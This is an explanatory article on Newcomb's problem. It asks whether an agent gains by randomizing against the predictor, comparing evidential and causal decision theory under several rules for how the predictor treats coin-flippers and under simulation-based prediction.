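# Randomizing Against Newcomb Predictors

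## What does it mean to randomize against a Newcomb predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and values. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a reliable predictor studied the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

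| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual debate is about which row to pick. An agent could also pick by tossing a coin, but the story so far leaves out how the predictor treats such an agent.

### The two arguments and the 0.5005 threshold

One-boxers argue from the predictor's record. The predictor has most likely foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes only the opaque box will most likely find the million there, and an agent who takes both will most likely leave with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, as comparing the two rows within each column shows. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. *A causal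 modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes the dominance easier to see by describing the agent as getting the opaque box no matter what and deciding only whether to take the $1,000 as well. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can both use the rule that an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference in terms of "the probability of a state if one performs an act". EDT treats this as an ordinary conditional probability, such as the probability of the million given that I one-box. CDT counts only what the act would bring about and holds fixed everything the act cannot influence.

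Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through both calculations for a predictor who is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT the two options are worth:

- One-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If R is 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, which means R only has to be above 0.5005, barely better than chance. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes, and it would rise only to 0.55 if the large prize were just ten times the small one.

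Let q be the agent's current probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to know how good the predictor is.

Nozick thought the puzzle had force only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, who favors two-boxing when predictions are merely good, thinks Nozick misjudged how people would choose, and points out that later authors often assume 90% accuracy. The arithmetic partly supports Neal, since anyone who accepts EDT should one-box even at an accuracy of 0.51.

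### Mixed strategies

Game theorists call the original actions pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to those actions and lets a chance device pick which one the agent carries out. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of one-boxing, p, fully describes a mixed strategy. One-boxing outright is p = 1, two-boxing outright is p = 0, and a fair coin gives p = 1/2. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, pictures an agent with a drawer full of coins of different known biases, each of which gives the agent one more option.

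The randomizing device has to be independent of the facts that the agent is uncertain about. Tossing a coin that landed on "both boxes" exactly when the million was in place would amount to looking inside the box. It also matters that the agent chooses to be uncertain about her own act. Zollman contrasts this with somebody who doesn't know what she will order for lunch tomorrow only because she hasn't thought about it yet. An agent with a mixed strategy has finished thinking and still doesn't know which action will follow.

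Neal suspects that hardly anyone facing Newcomb's boxes would randomize. Most people who think about the standard problem end up preferring one option, and a person who ends up indifferent can just pick, swayed by some unconscious bias, without using a randomizing device. That seems right about typical participants, but it leaves open what would happen to one who did flip a coin.

### What the predictor can foresee

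The phrase "a predictor with accuracy R" is harder to interpret when people choose by tossing coins. In an example from Neal, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee individual tosses, so it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. It is right 80% of the time, both among people who end up taking one box and among those who end up taking two. Judged by accuracy alone, it looks like an ordinary Newcomb predictor with R = 0.8.

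Now suppose you are in the first group and know it. You can work out that the million is in your box. If your coin lands on one-boxing, the predictor will certainly have been right, and if it lands on two-boxing, the predictor will certainly have been wrong. The 0.8 is still correct as an average over your two possible tosses, but the way your coin lands is no longer evidence about the contents of the box, and that evidence was what the argument for one-boxing relied on. (If everyone used a fair coin, the predictor would be right exactly half the time, which is just under the 0.5005 threshold.)

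So a single accuracy figure isn't enough, and we need to know what the predictor is accurate about. It might foresee:

- that the agent will randomize at all
- the probabilities the agent will use, which here means the value of p
- how the device will land, and so which action the agent will actually take

We can call the last of these abilities outcome foresight. A predictor can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might learn from an interview that somebody settles hard questions by chance, without learning what odds that person favors. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* retells a story in which Death predicts where a traveler will be, and a merchant offers the traveler a fair coin to decide the destination. Death can foresee that the traveler will accept the coin, and anyone who knows the coin is fair knows the probabilities, but Death cannot foresee whether it will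 land heads or tails.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) formalizes the same distinction for a player, Alice, who can simulate a robot before she moves against it. Alice learns the robot's probabilities from mixed-strategy simulation and its exact action from pure-strategy simulation. If the robot picks its moves uniformly at random, pure-strategy simulation lets her win every time, while mixed-strategy simulation tells her only that each move is equally likely.

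A Newcomb predictor must fill the box before the agent randomizes, so outcome foresight means working out the result in advance. Whether the predictor can do this depends a lot on the randomizing device.

### Physical chance, pseudorandom numbers and phone numbers

The obvious way to randomize is with a physical device, such as a coin, a die or a quantum measurement. The merchant's coin in Lu's story is "truly indeterministic", so a predictor cannot compute the result from anything that exists before the toss. Ordinary coins may be predictable. Neal considers a predictor that simulates a participant's thoughts in full detail. Such a predictor would also have to simulate the participant's surroundings, and might accurately simulate a coin in the air.

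Pseudorandom numbers come from a deterministic calculation whose output looks random to anyone who lacks the starting value, or seed. They vary in quality. Icard (2019) remarks in *Why Be Random?* that a very crude source will do for some tasks, such as whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or even number. Cryptography, by contrast, needs numbers that virtually no conceivable computer could predict, and when Icard wrote, whether methods for producing them existed depended on major unproven conjectures.

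You could also use what Neal calls mental randomization, for example by deciding to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them up, so to you the rule works like a coin toss. But your phone number already determines the answer, so a predictor who has the number and guesses your rule will know the result before you do.

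Many researchers have doubted that people can behave randomly without a trick like this. People who try to write down random sequences tend to produce detectable patterns, such as too few long runs of the same move. But Icard cites a 1992 experiment by Rapoport and Budescu in which people who played for money against an opponent produced sequences that passed fairly stringent statistical tests. I wouldn't rely on this result much for Newcomb's problem, because those tests look for patterns in past moves, and a predictor who has examined the person's brain has much more information.

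Whether something counts as random therefore depends on the observer. A phone number is random enough against a stranger, but not against somebody who can simulate your thinking. Zollman makes a related point about agents who toss coins to escape a hostile predictor. Such an agent wants the predictor to be uncertain about its action, and would be just as happy to settle on an action for sure if the predictor stayed uncertain. Below, "unpredictable randomness" means chance whose outcome the predictor in question cannot foresee.

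### Why a coin normally cannot help

Outside problems with predictors, there is a short, general argument that randomizing never makes an agent better off. Icard opens with a driver at an empty intersection who is tempted to run the stop sign but worries about a hidden patrol officer. Given the driver's probability that an officer is watching, either stopping or driving through has the higher expected value, or the two are equal. If one is better, deciding by coin toss adds a chance of choosing the worse one. If they are equal, the coin toss doesn't change the expected value.

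In general, suppose the probabilities of the relevant states of the world stay the same whatever mixture the agent picks. Then:

value of the mixture = p × (value of the first option) + (1 − p) × (value of the second option)

This is a weighted average, so it cannot be larger than the largest number being averaged. For a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem, the formula gives 1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p). Each percentage point of one-boxing costs $10, whatever q is, so the best mixture is to two-box with certainty.

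Icard accepts this argument but thinks it leaves out agents with limited resources. Suppose an agent with only two memory states watches a long series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. After 500 tosses, this is scarcely better than chance, because a tails has almost certainly turned up with either bias. The agent can make up for the missing memory by randomizing. If it returns to the 99% guess with a probability of about 3% at each later heads, it is right at least 77% of the time. Icard also defends randomizing when an agent has run out of time to think and a random option looks best so far. These are good reasons to randomize, but they would apply just as well without a predictor.

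A predictor can break the premise that the probabilities stay the same. Icard illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before choosing a move. If you play any one move for certain, you lose. If you play each with probability one third, you are equally likely to win, draw or lose. The mixture is therefore worth more than the average of the three moves played for certain, since each of those loses.

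The same thing can happen with Newcomb's boxes. Let f(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for an agent who one-boxes with probability p, and assume that the predictor cannot foresee how the device will land. Putting f(p) in place of the fixed q gives:

value of the mixture = 1,000,000 × f(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

The second term is still linear in p, but the first varies with f, which need not be linear. If, at some intermediate p, f rises far enough above the straight line between its values at p = 0 and p = 1, that mixture can be worth more than either pure option.

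Whether the agent is entitled to make this substitution is the old quarrel between EDT and CDT again. In the rock-paper-scissors game, your choice of probabilities causes the opponent's move. In Newcomb's problem the predictor acted first, so the agent's choice of p is only evidence about the box. An agent who follows EDT uses f(p). An agent who follows CDT and is already standing in front of the boxes keeps q fixed, and for that agent the averaging argument survives intact. (An agent who could settle on p before the predictor's examination would be in a different position, since the choice would then influence what goes into the box, and both theories would use f(p).)

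The standard description of the problem gives the value of f at only two points. An agent who is sure to one-box finds the million with probability R, so f(1) = R, and an agent who is sure to two-box finds it with probability 1 − R, so f(0) = 1 − R. Whoever states the problem can choose the values in between. Nozick stipulated in an endnote that a predictor who expects the agent to randomize leaves the box empty.

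## What does the predictor do to an agent who randomizes, and what is a mixture then worth?

In Nozick's endnote, f is zero for anyone who randomizes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. An agent who one-boxes with probability 0.75 can then expect $250. Later authors specify the predictor differently, and under their versions the same agent can expect either about $750,000 or slightly more than $1 million.

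### Three response rules

Nozick's rule is the punishing one, with f(p) = 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the box is empty. The endnote applies it to people who consciously randomize, such as by flipping a coin or letting the color of the next object they see decide. Five years later, Nozick restated the rule more broadly in a reply to readers' letters, published in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column as *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). That version omits the word "consciously" and leaves the box empty for anyone who will base the choice on "some random event".

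The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), has the predictor copy the agent's odds instead. This is the mirroring rule: if you will one-box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p, so f(p) = p. Aaronson mentions it in parentheses, as a warning to readers who hope to escape the paradox with a coin. When a commenter objected that nobody can predict a coin flip with 100% accuracy, Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs the probabilities. For the same reason Aaronson doubts that quantum mechanics removes the problem, since a predictor who knew the quantum state of your brain could still work out how likely you were to make each choice. (Whether anyone could learn that state is another matter, because physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.)

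The threshold rule comes from a blog post, *Cheating Omega*, which calls the predictor Omega, as is common online. The narrator installs a phone app that performs quantum coin flips and commits to flipping twice and taking both boxes only after two tails. Omega knows the plan but cannot foresee the flips. It must either fill the box or leave it empty, and since the chance of one-boxing is 75%, it forecasts one-boxing and puts the million in. The post compares this to drawing candies from an urn that holds three purple candies for every yellow one. The best forecast for the next four draws is purple every time, even though you expect about one yellow. So f(p) = 1 if p is above one half, and otherwise f(p) = 0.

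A predictor that maximizes its accuracy follows the threshold rule. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability g, the forecast is right with probability g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p). When p is above one half, this rises with g, so the predictor does best by always forecasting one-boxing. A mirroring predictor gives up some accuracy. A predictor that runs several simulations of the agent and goes with the majority falls between the two, and its probability of forecasting one-boxing rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as p does.

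In all of these rules, p must be the probability from the predictor's point of view. One commenter on *Cheating Omega* describes it as the probability Omega would assign if it knew nearly everything about your brain and surroundings, except the one source of chance it cannot see. So an agent who decides by phone number has a p of 0 or 1 against a predictor who knows the number and the method. The probability must also account for everything that might happen before you act. If your coins give you a 0.75 chance of one-boxing, but there is an even chance that you will lose your nerve, ignore the coins and take both boxes, your p is 0.375, and a threshold predictor will leave the box empty.

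### The value of a mixture

As before, the value of a mixture, V(p) for short, is

V(p) = 1,000,000 × f(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

You can check this by adding up the payoffs for the four combinations of full or empty box and one or two boxes taken, each weighted by its probability, as Aaronson does for the mirroring rule. That calculation treats the filling of the box and the coin toss as independent given p, so the probability of a full box and one-boxing is p × p, the probability of a full box and two-boxing is p × (1 − p), and so on. The sum simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p).

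For a predictor who makes no mistakes about agents who choose outright, the three rules give these values:

| Probability of one-boxing | Punishing rule | Mirroring rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $750,250 | $1,000,250 |
| Just above 0.5 | Just under $500 | Just over $500,500 | Just under $1,000,500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

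Under the punishing rule, every mixture is worth less than two-boxing outright. The agent loses the million by randomizing, and whenever it ends up one-boxing, it also forgoes the $1,000. An agent who one-boxes with probability 0.999 has an expected payoff of $1. Under the mirroring rule, each percentage point of one-boxing probability adds $9,990 to the expected payoff. A mixture beats one-boxing only under the threshold rule, and by less than $500.

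These results are cases of a general test. If f(1) = 1, one-boxing is worth exactly $1,000,000, so a mixture beats it only when 1,000,000 × f(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p) is more than 1,000,000. Rearranging gives:

f(p) > 1 − (1 − p)/1,000

For the two-flip plan, f has to be above 0.99975, and for a nearly fair coin, above 0.9995. The predictor has to treat someone who might well take both boxes almost exactly as it treats someone who certainly won't. Even then, because f cannot be higher than 1, a coin adds less than $1,000 to the million that the agent could have had for sure.

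The test also works for an agent who isn't sure which rule the predictor follows, because f(p) can be an average over the possibilities. Suppose you think Omega follows the threshold rule but give probability c to the mirroring rule. Randomizing gains you 1,000 × (1 − p) if Omega follows the threshold rule and costs you 999,000 × (1 − p) if it mirrors. The plan pays only if c is below 1 in 1,000, whatever p you choose. If the alternative is the punishing rule instead, the two-flip plan pays only if c is below 1 in 4,000. It is hard to be that confident about how Omega treats coin flips, so the practical case for flipping looks weak even if every step in *Cheating Omega* is right.

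### Outcome foresight and noisy predictors

A predictor with outcome foresight fills the box exactly when the coin will land on one-boxing. The agent then gets $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 with probability 1 − p, which gives the same expected value as under the mirroring rule. Here the filling depends on the coin, but this doesn't change the expected value, which depends only on how often the box is full and how often the agent takes both boxes.

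The two predictors still differ in how often they are right. With the two-flip plan, a predictor with outcome foresight is always right, and a mirroring predictor is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The payouts also vary more under mirroring. Almost 19% of the time the agent takes one box and finds nothing, and just as often the agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. Neither can happen under outcome foresight. A risk-averse agent would care about this a little, but Neal, like most authors, assumes that money's value to the agent is proportional to the amount.

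Two other arrangements also make the two-flip plan worth $750,250. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggests that Omega could remove money from the box in proportion to the probability of two-boxing, which would leave $750,000 in it for this plan. The post's author objects that this is a different game, since the original predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty. The post ends with Omega confessing that it never predicted anything. It fills the box by a quantum coin flip and has committed to destroying the universe whenever its supposed prediction turns out wrong. The narrator averages over the surviving worlds, finds that two flips are worth $750,250, the same as if Omega had foreseen the coins, and decides to one-box.

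So far the predictor has made no errors about agents who choose outright. *Cheating Omega* also works through a noisy threshold predictor that rolls a hundred-sided quantum die and reverses its forecast on one of the hundred numbers. For agents who choose outright, it is right 99% of the time. The two-flip plan is worth $990,250, against $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The advantage is still $250, because the noise lowers the chance of a full box equally for every p above one half. With a predictor that is right 50.1% of the time, the values are:

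- Two flips: $501,250
- One-boxing: $501,000
- Two-boxing: $500,000

When the predictor is right exactly 50% of the time, its forecast carries no information, and two-boxing is best, with an expected payoff of $501,000. Flipping a coin does equally well when 1,000,000 × R + 500 = 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. This gives R = 0.50025. Access to a coin therefore halves the small margin over chance that the predictor needs before two-boxing outright stops being the best policy.

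The post's conclusion from these figures, that "Given quantum dice, Newcomb's problem is not Newcomblike," seems too strong. Against the 99% predictor, two-boxing outright still costs nearly a million dollars, and an agent who mixes still has to be more likely than not to take one box. Using the dice changes the best policy but raises its value by less than $500.

Noise doesn't help the coin under the mirroring rule either. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning program against a predictor that reads its policy, with an accuracy setting α between 0.5 and 1. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

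f(p) = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With α = 1 this is the plain mirroring rule, and with α = 0.5 it is a blind guess. It is a straight line in p for every α, so V(p) is also a straight line and is highest at one end. When α is 0.75, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same values for a predictor of that accuracy. The learning program found the better policy at each setting, two-boxing when α was below 0.55 and one-boxing when it was above. A switch at 0.55 is consistent with a large prize worth ten times the small one, rather than the usual thousand times.

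### What EDT and CDT choose

An evidential decision theorist picks the p with the highest V(p). Under the punishing and mirroring rules that means one-boxing outright.

Under the threshold rule, EDT recommends a coin, but there is no best coin. For any p above one half, a slightly lower p that is still above one half is worth slightly more, and at exactly one half the box is empty and the value falls to $500. This isn't a problem in practice, because the bias of a real coin is never known exactly. Suppose your coin's bias may be off by up to one percentage point in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and the predictor can measure the true bias. Then the best target is 0.51, which is worth $1,000,490 on average. Aiming for 0.509 instead would gain you about a dollar if the box is full, but the 5% chance that the true bias is below one half would reduce your expected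 payoff by about $50,000.

A causal decision theorist who is already facing the boxes still takes both and, if the predictor is accurate, leaves with $1,000 under every rule. Neal says the mirroring rule preserves the point of Newcomb's problem, because EDT still recommends p = 1 and CDT still recommends p = 0. The two theories also disagree under the threshold rule, though less neatly.

A causal decision theorist who could commit to a value of p before the prediction would choose the same value as an evidential decision theorist. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the economist Robin Hanson calls this a standard example of time inconsistency, because the agent is better off beforehand being someone who won't take both boxes, but is better off taking both when it is time to choose.

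The commitment has to come before the predictor's evidence is fixed, which may be long before the predictor announces anything. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes during its life can influence that prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing from every point of view after birth.

The agent also has to stick to the commitment. Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* planned to decide on one box while the predictor was gathering evidence, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. The two-flip plan has the same weakness. Suppose a causal decision theorist adopts it in time for Omega to notice, and the first flip comes up heads. The plan calls for one box, but taking both would bring $1,000 more, and CDT gives no reason to obey the coin. An Omega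 that understands the agent will predict this and treat p as 0. The agent therefore needs a way to bind its later self, which *Cheating Omega* compares to throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. An evidential decision theorist needs this less, because the thought of disobeying the coin would be evidence that Omega had expected it and left the box empty.

The jumps in f make it harder to reconcile CDT with the policy it would have committed to. Cooper and colleagues attempt this by letting the agent suspect that it may itself be part of the prediction. They let the predictor's behavior be almost any function of p, but their positive results require at least continuity, and they prove that the approach fails for at least some discontinuous functions. The mirroring rule is continuous, but the punishing rule jumps at p = 1 and the threshold rule jumps at p = 1/2.

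### Is the punishing rule reasonable?

Neal calls Nozick's rule "an unmotivated restriction on how Participants may choose". Everyone would find it odd if the predictor left the box empty because the participant used logarithms while deliberating, and Neal thinks it is just as odd to penalize randomizing, a method of deciding that people commonly use in games.

The comparison isn't perfect, because coins make an agent harder to predict and logarithms don't. A predictor who cares about its record therefore has a reason to discourage coins. But the mirroring rule already does so without singling anyone out, since any increase in the probability of two-boxing costs the agent money. The punishing rule is harsher than necessary if the aim is only to keep the original dilemma intact.

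*Newcomb's Problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes a related objection that an empty box for people who flip coins "violates algorithm-independence", the principle that the payoff should depend on what the agent chooses and not on the procedure that led to the choice. The article proposes instead that Omega can predict coin flips. That is a natural fix for an ordinary coin, which a good enough physicist might be able to predict. For a truly indeterministic device, the predictor would have to see the future, and Neal rules such predictors out of the problem at the start.

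It is also hard to decide who counts as randomizing. In Aaronson's post, someone standing in front of the boxes tries to evade the predictor by following a stray memory of summer camp. This person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The person was consciously trying to be unpredictable, but no chance was involved, and a predictor that could simulate the memory would also get 27. If this counts as consciously randomizing, a punishing predictor leaves the box empty. A mirroring or threshold predictor that foresees the answer has p = 1 and puts the million in. People who end up indifferent and just pick are a harder case. They aren't consciously randomizing in the sense of the 1969 endnote, yet they may be no easier to predict than someone with a die.

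In defense of the rule, it doesn't ask much of the predictor. Deciding to toss a coin is a decision like any other, and a being who can tell from a brain scan whether you will take one box can presumably tell whether you will reach for a coin. It doesn't have to foresee how the coin lands. This shows that a predictor could enforce the rule, which is a different matter from having a good reason to. (Other puzzles use similar penalties, including one about a seller who punishes buyers for randomizing.)

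One commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed a stricter rule, that Omega leave the box empty unless the agent will one-box with probability 1. Others replied that nobody meets this condition, because even an agent that could read its own source code couldn't rule out dying before it chose or some outside force interfering. If everyone has some small chance of slipping, the box is empty for everyone and the best policy is to take both. An agent who intends to one-box but has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping and taking both can expect a tenth of a cent. Nozick's own wording avoids this problem, because a person who has a heart attack on the way to the boxes hasn't based a choice on a random event.

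The commenter then lowered the requirement to a probability above 99.95%. This lets an agent with a small chance of slipping still get the million, but it also makes deliberate randomizing profitable again. An agent who one-boxes with probability just above 0.9995 gets the million for certain and the extra $1,000 about once in 2,000 tries, a gain of just under 50 cents on average. In general, if the predictor fills the box for every p above some cutoff k, the agent can gain up to $1,000 × (1 − k) by mixing. *Cheating Omega* sets k at one half. A predictor can make the gain arbitrarily small by raising k, but it can remove the gain entirely only by also leaving the box empty for everyone who might slip.

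### Randomizers and the predictor's record

The usual story says that the predictor has an excellent record, and coins are hard to square with that. Here is how often each kind of predictor is right about an agent who randomizes, if we count an empty box as a forecast of two-boxing:

| Predictor | Agent one-boxes with probability 0.75 | Agent one-boxes with probability 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing | 25% | 49% |
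| Mirroring | 62.5% | 50.02% |
| Threshold | 75% | 51% |
| With outcome foresight | 100% | 100% |

No predictor without outcome foresight can do better than the threshold predictor, which barely beats guessing against a nearly fair coin. Yet the Omega of *Cheating Omega* has played many times without error, and Arbital's has been right in all 67 trials. If ten of those 67 people had used the two-flip plan, a threshold predictor would have had only a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) of predicting all ten correctly, while a predictor with outcome foresight would have been certain to.

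A spotless record may therefore mean that nobody has tried a coin before, in which case it contains no information about how Omega treats people who do. Or it may mean that people have tried and Omega foresaw how their coins would land, in which case a coin is worth no more than it is under the mirroring rule. Since a one-in-a-thousand chance of outcome foresight is enough to cancel the benefit, the record is a good reason not to use a coin.

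Neal states the conflict more exactly, using conditions that a proper Newcomb problem has to meet. Condition (i) is that, in the record as an outsider sees it, the predictor is right with probability R both among participants who take one box and among those who take two. Condition (k) is that nothing you know while deliberating, including how your deliberation is going, should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the action you take. You need condition (k) to put R into the EDT calculation, because without it your private knowledge might make the general record irrelevant to your case.

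Unpredictable randomness can make condition (k) fail even when condition (i) holds. In Neal's example of the 0.8 and 0.2 groups, R = 0.8 for both actions in the record, so condition (i) holds. But if you know you are in the first group, the forecast is right with probability 1 given that you take one box and 0 given that you take both, so condition (k) fails.

As a repair, Neal suggests a weaker condition, (k'), which drops the reference to the action. It requires that your private knowledge, including any decision to randomize, leave the overall probability of a correct forecast at R. The example satisfies (k'), because 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. However, (k') no longer supports the usual argument for one-boxing, which relied on the probability of a correct forecast given each action. It also holds in the example only because everybody uses odds of 0.8 or 0.2. If one participant switches to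 0.51, the probability of a correct forecast for that person falls to 0.51, and (k') fails. No predictor can be right 80% of the time for everybody, let alone 99%, if people can decide by tossing a fair coin that it cannot foresee.

Neal notes that if observers could see p, they could score a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half. By that standard, a threshold predictor is never wrong, even about someone who uses 0.51. But in the usual story, the predictor's record is based on which boxes people took, which is all that later participants normally get to see. For the standard problem, Neal prefers to set randomizers aside, since the conditions only have to hold for most participants.

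This is sensible as long as such people are rare. Under the threshold rule, they distort the record unevenly. Imagine 1,000 participants, of whom 800 one-box outright, 100 two-box outright, and 100 toss a coin that barely favors one-boxing. A threshold predictor fills the box for all 100 coin-tossers, and about 50 of them take both boxes. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%, but it is right about only two thirds of the roughly 150 people who take both boxes. The other 50 or so leave with $1,001,000. Condition (i) now fails too, and the next participant who looks up how two-boxers have done will find many millionaires. One-boxing still looks far better here, at $1,000,000 against an average of about $334,000. This would reverse only in a population with almost no outright two-boxers.

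*Cheating Omega* discusses how Omega should respond to randomizers if its goal is to get people to one-box. It could leave the box empty for people who use dice, but that would lower its accuracy further and might persuade later participants that its forecasts are worthless. The post compares randomizing to a tragedy of the commons, because each person who tosses a coin gains at most a few hundred dollars but damages a record that everyone relies on. A newcomer who sees the damaged record cannot tell whether Omega has begun to punish randomizers or the earlier participants were just hard to predict.

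## What if the predictor works by running copies of the agent?

So far, the response rule f has been whatever the person posing the problem chose. If the predictor instead works by running copies of the agent and observing their choices, f follows from how many copies it runs, how it combines their choices, and whether a copy's coin lands the same way as the agent's. Copies also raise again the dispute over whether to take one box or two, because the agent may be unable to tell whether it is a copy.

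### Why a very accurate predictor might need a copy

A predictor can do fairly well without copies. Neal describes one that sorts participants into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and uses data on what people in each category have chosen before. This would work with present-day technology and could beat the 0.5005 threshold, but Neal doubts that it could reach an accuracy like 0.9999. Somebody's choice may depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or on whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Brain data detailed enough to capture this would differ so much between people that earlier participants would be a poor guide. To reach such high accuracy, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's brain and the room they are in.

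Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion by noting that you could base your choice on any childhood memory. Anyone who can reliably predict the choice must then be able to predict everything else about you, so Aaronson calls the task "you-complete". (Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class.) Aaronson also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so an accurate predictor contains a copy of you by definition.

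Commenters on the post weren't convinced. One suggested that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Another doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a decision on an arbitrary aspect of their experience. A third argued that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. These objections seem right about people with settled views, who are probably easy to predict. The argument that the predictor needs a copy depends on people who dither or deliberately follow stray thoughts.

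### How a copy gives CDT a reason to one-box

Suppose the predictor runs one detailed copy of you. According to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the copy is conscious and has the same thoughts as you. You can't tell which one you are by pinching yourself, because the copy does that too.

If you are the real participant, the boxes are already filled and one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. With equal credence in the two possibilities, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

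0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

Neal gives this calculation, as do Cooper and colleagues. EDT also recommends taking one box. In Neal's version, it favors one box by $999,000 × R, which is about twice CDT's margin when R is close to 1. Neal explains that the margins differ because CDT counts the effect of only one "you", while two of you are making this choice.

One-boxing has the higher causal value whenever your probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001, so the credences don't have to be equal. Cooper and colleagues construct a predictor with 75% accuracy that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a copy or fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether your probability of being the copy should then be 1/4 or 1/3, but both are far above 1 in 1,001.

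The argument requires the copy to care about the real participant. A copy that cared only about its own fate would have nothing at stake, since the predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. If you would be indifferent in this way as a copy, you should choose as if you were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and it can never be sure that it isn't the real one. The indifference may even be incoherent, since ordinary self-interest already involves caring about a future person who isn't quite the same as you are now.

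Neal had published the argument before, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). That paper suggests another way to avoid the problem, which is that you may have meant to give the money to charity all along. It also answers Nozick's argument that a friend who could see into both boxes would surely advise you to take both. It replies that if you are the copy, your friend may not be there, and that a friend who was there and understood the situation would advise you to take only one box.

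You could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that as a possible reading, but says it makes a Newcomb problem with very high accuracy impossible. Either way, EDT loses some support, because one-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only copies can make it that accurate, CDT recommends one-boxing in those cases too.

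The copy also has to be unable to tell that it is a copy. If it could tell from flaws in its surroundings, the agent's best plan would be to take one box when it is the copy and both when it is the real participant, and the predictor would no longer be accurate.

### Does the copy's coin land the same way?

Suppose you choose by tossing a coin. If the simulation models the coin in enough detail that the copy's coin always lands the same way as yours, the predictor has outcome foresight, and mixing only costs you money. If the copy's coin is independent of yours, a run shows the predictor only one action drawn with your probabilities. The predictor learns neither the probabilities themselves nor the action you will take.

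*A puzzle for causal decision theory* (Schwarz 2008) describes a game between two perfect duplicates, in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe. Each player gets a payoff of 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. They know they will choose alike, so option 2 looks better.

A commenter noticed that tossing a fair coin seems to improve on this. If the players' coins landed independently, they would choose differently half the time, and each could expect 1.25. But the players are duplicates, so their coins land alike, and each gets either 1 or nothing. That averages 0.5, less than choosing option 2 outright. Schwarz replied that this was a good point, and that the post had left out mixed strategies only for simplicity.

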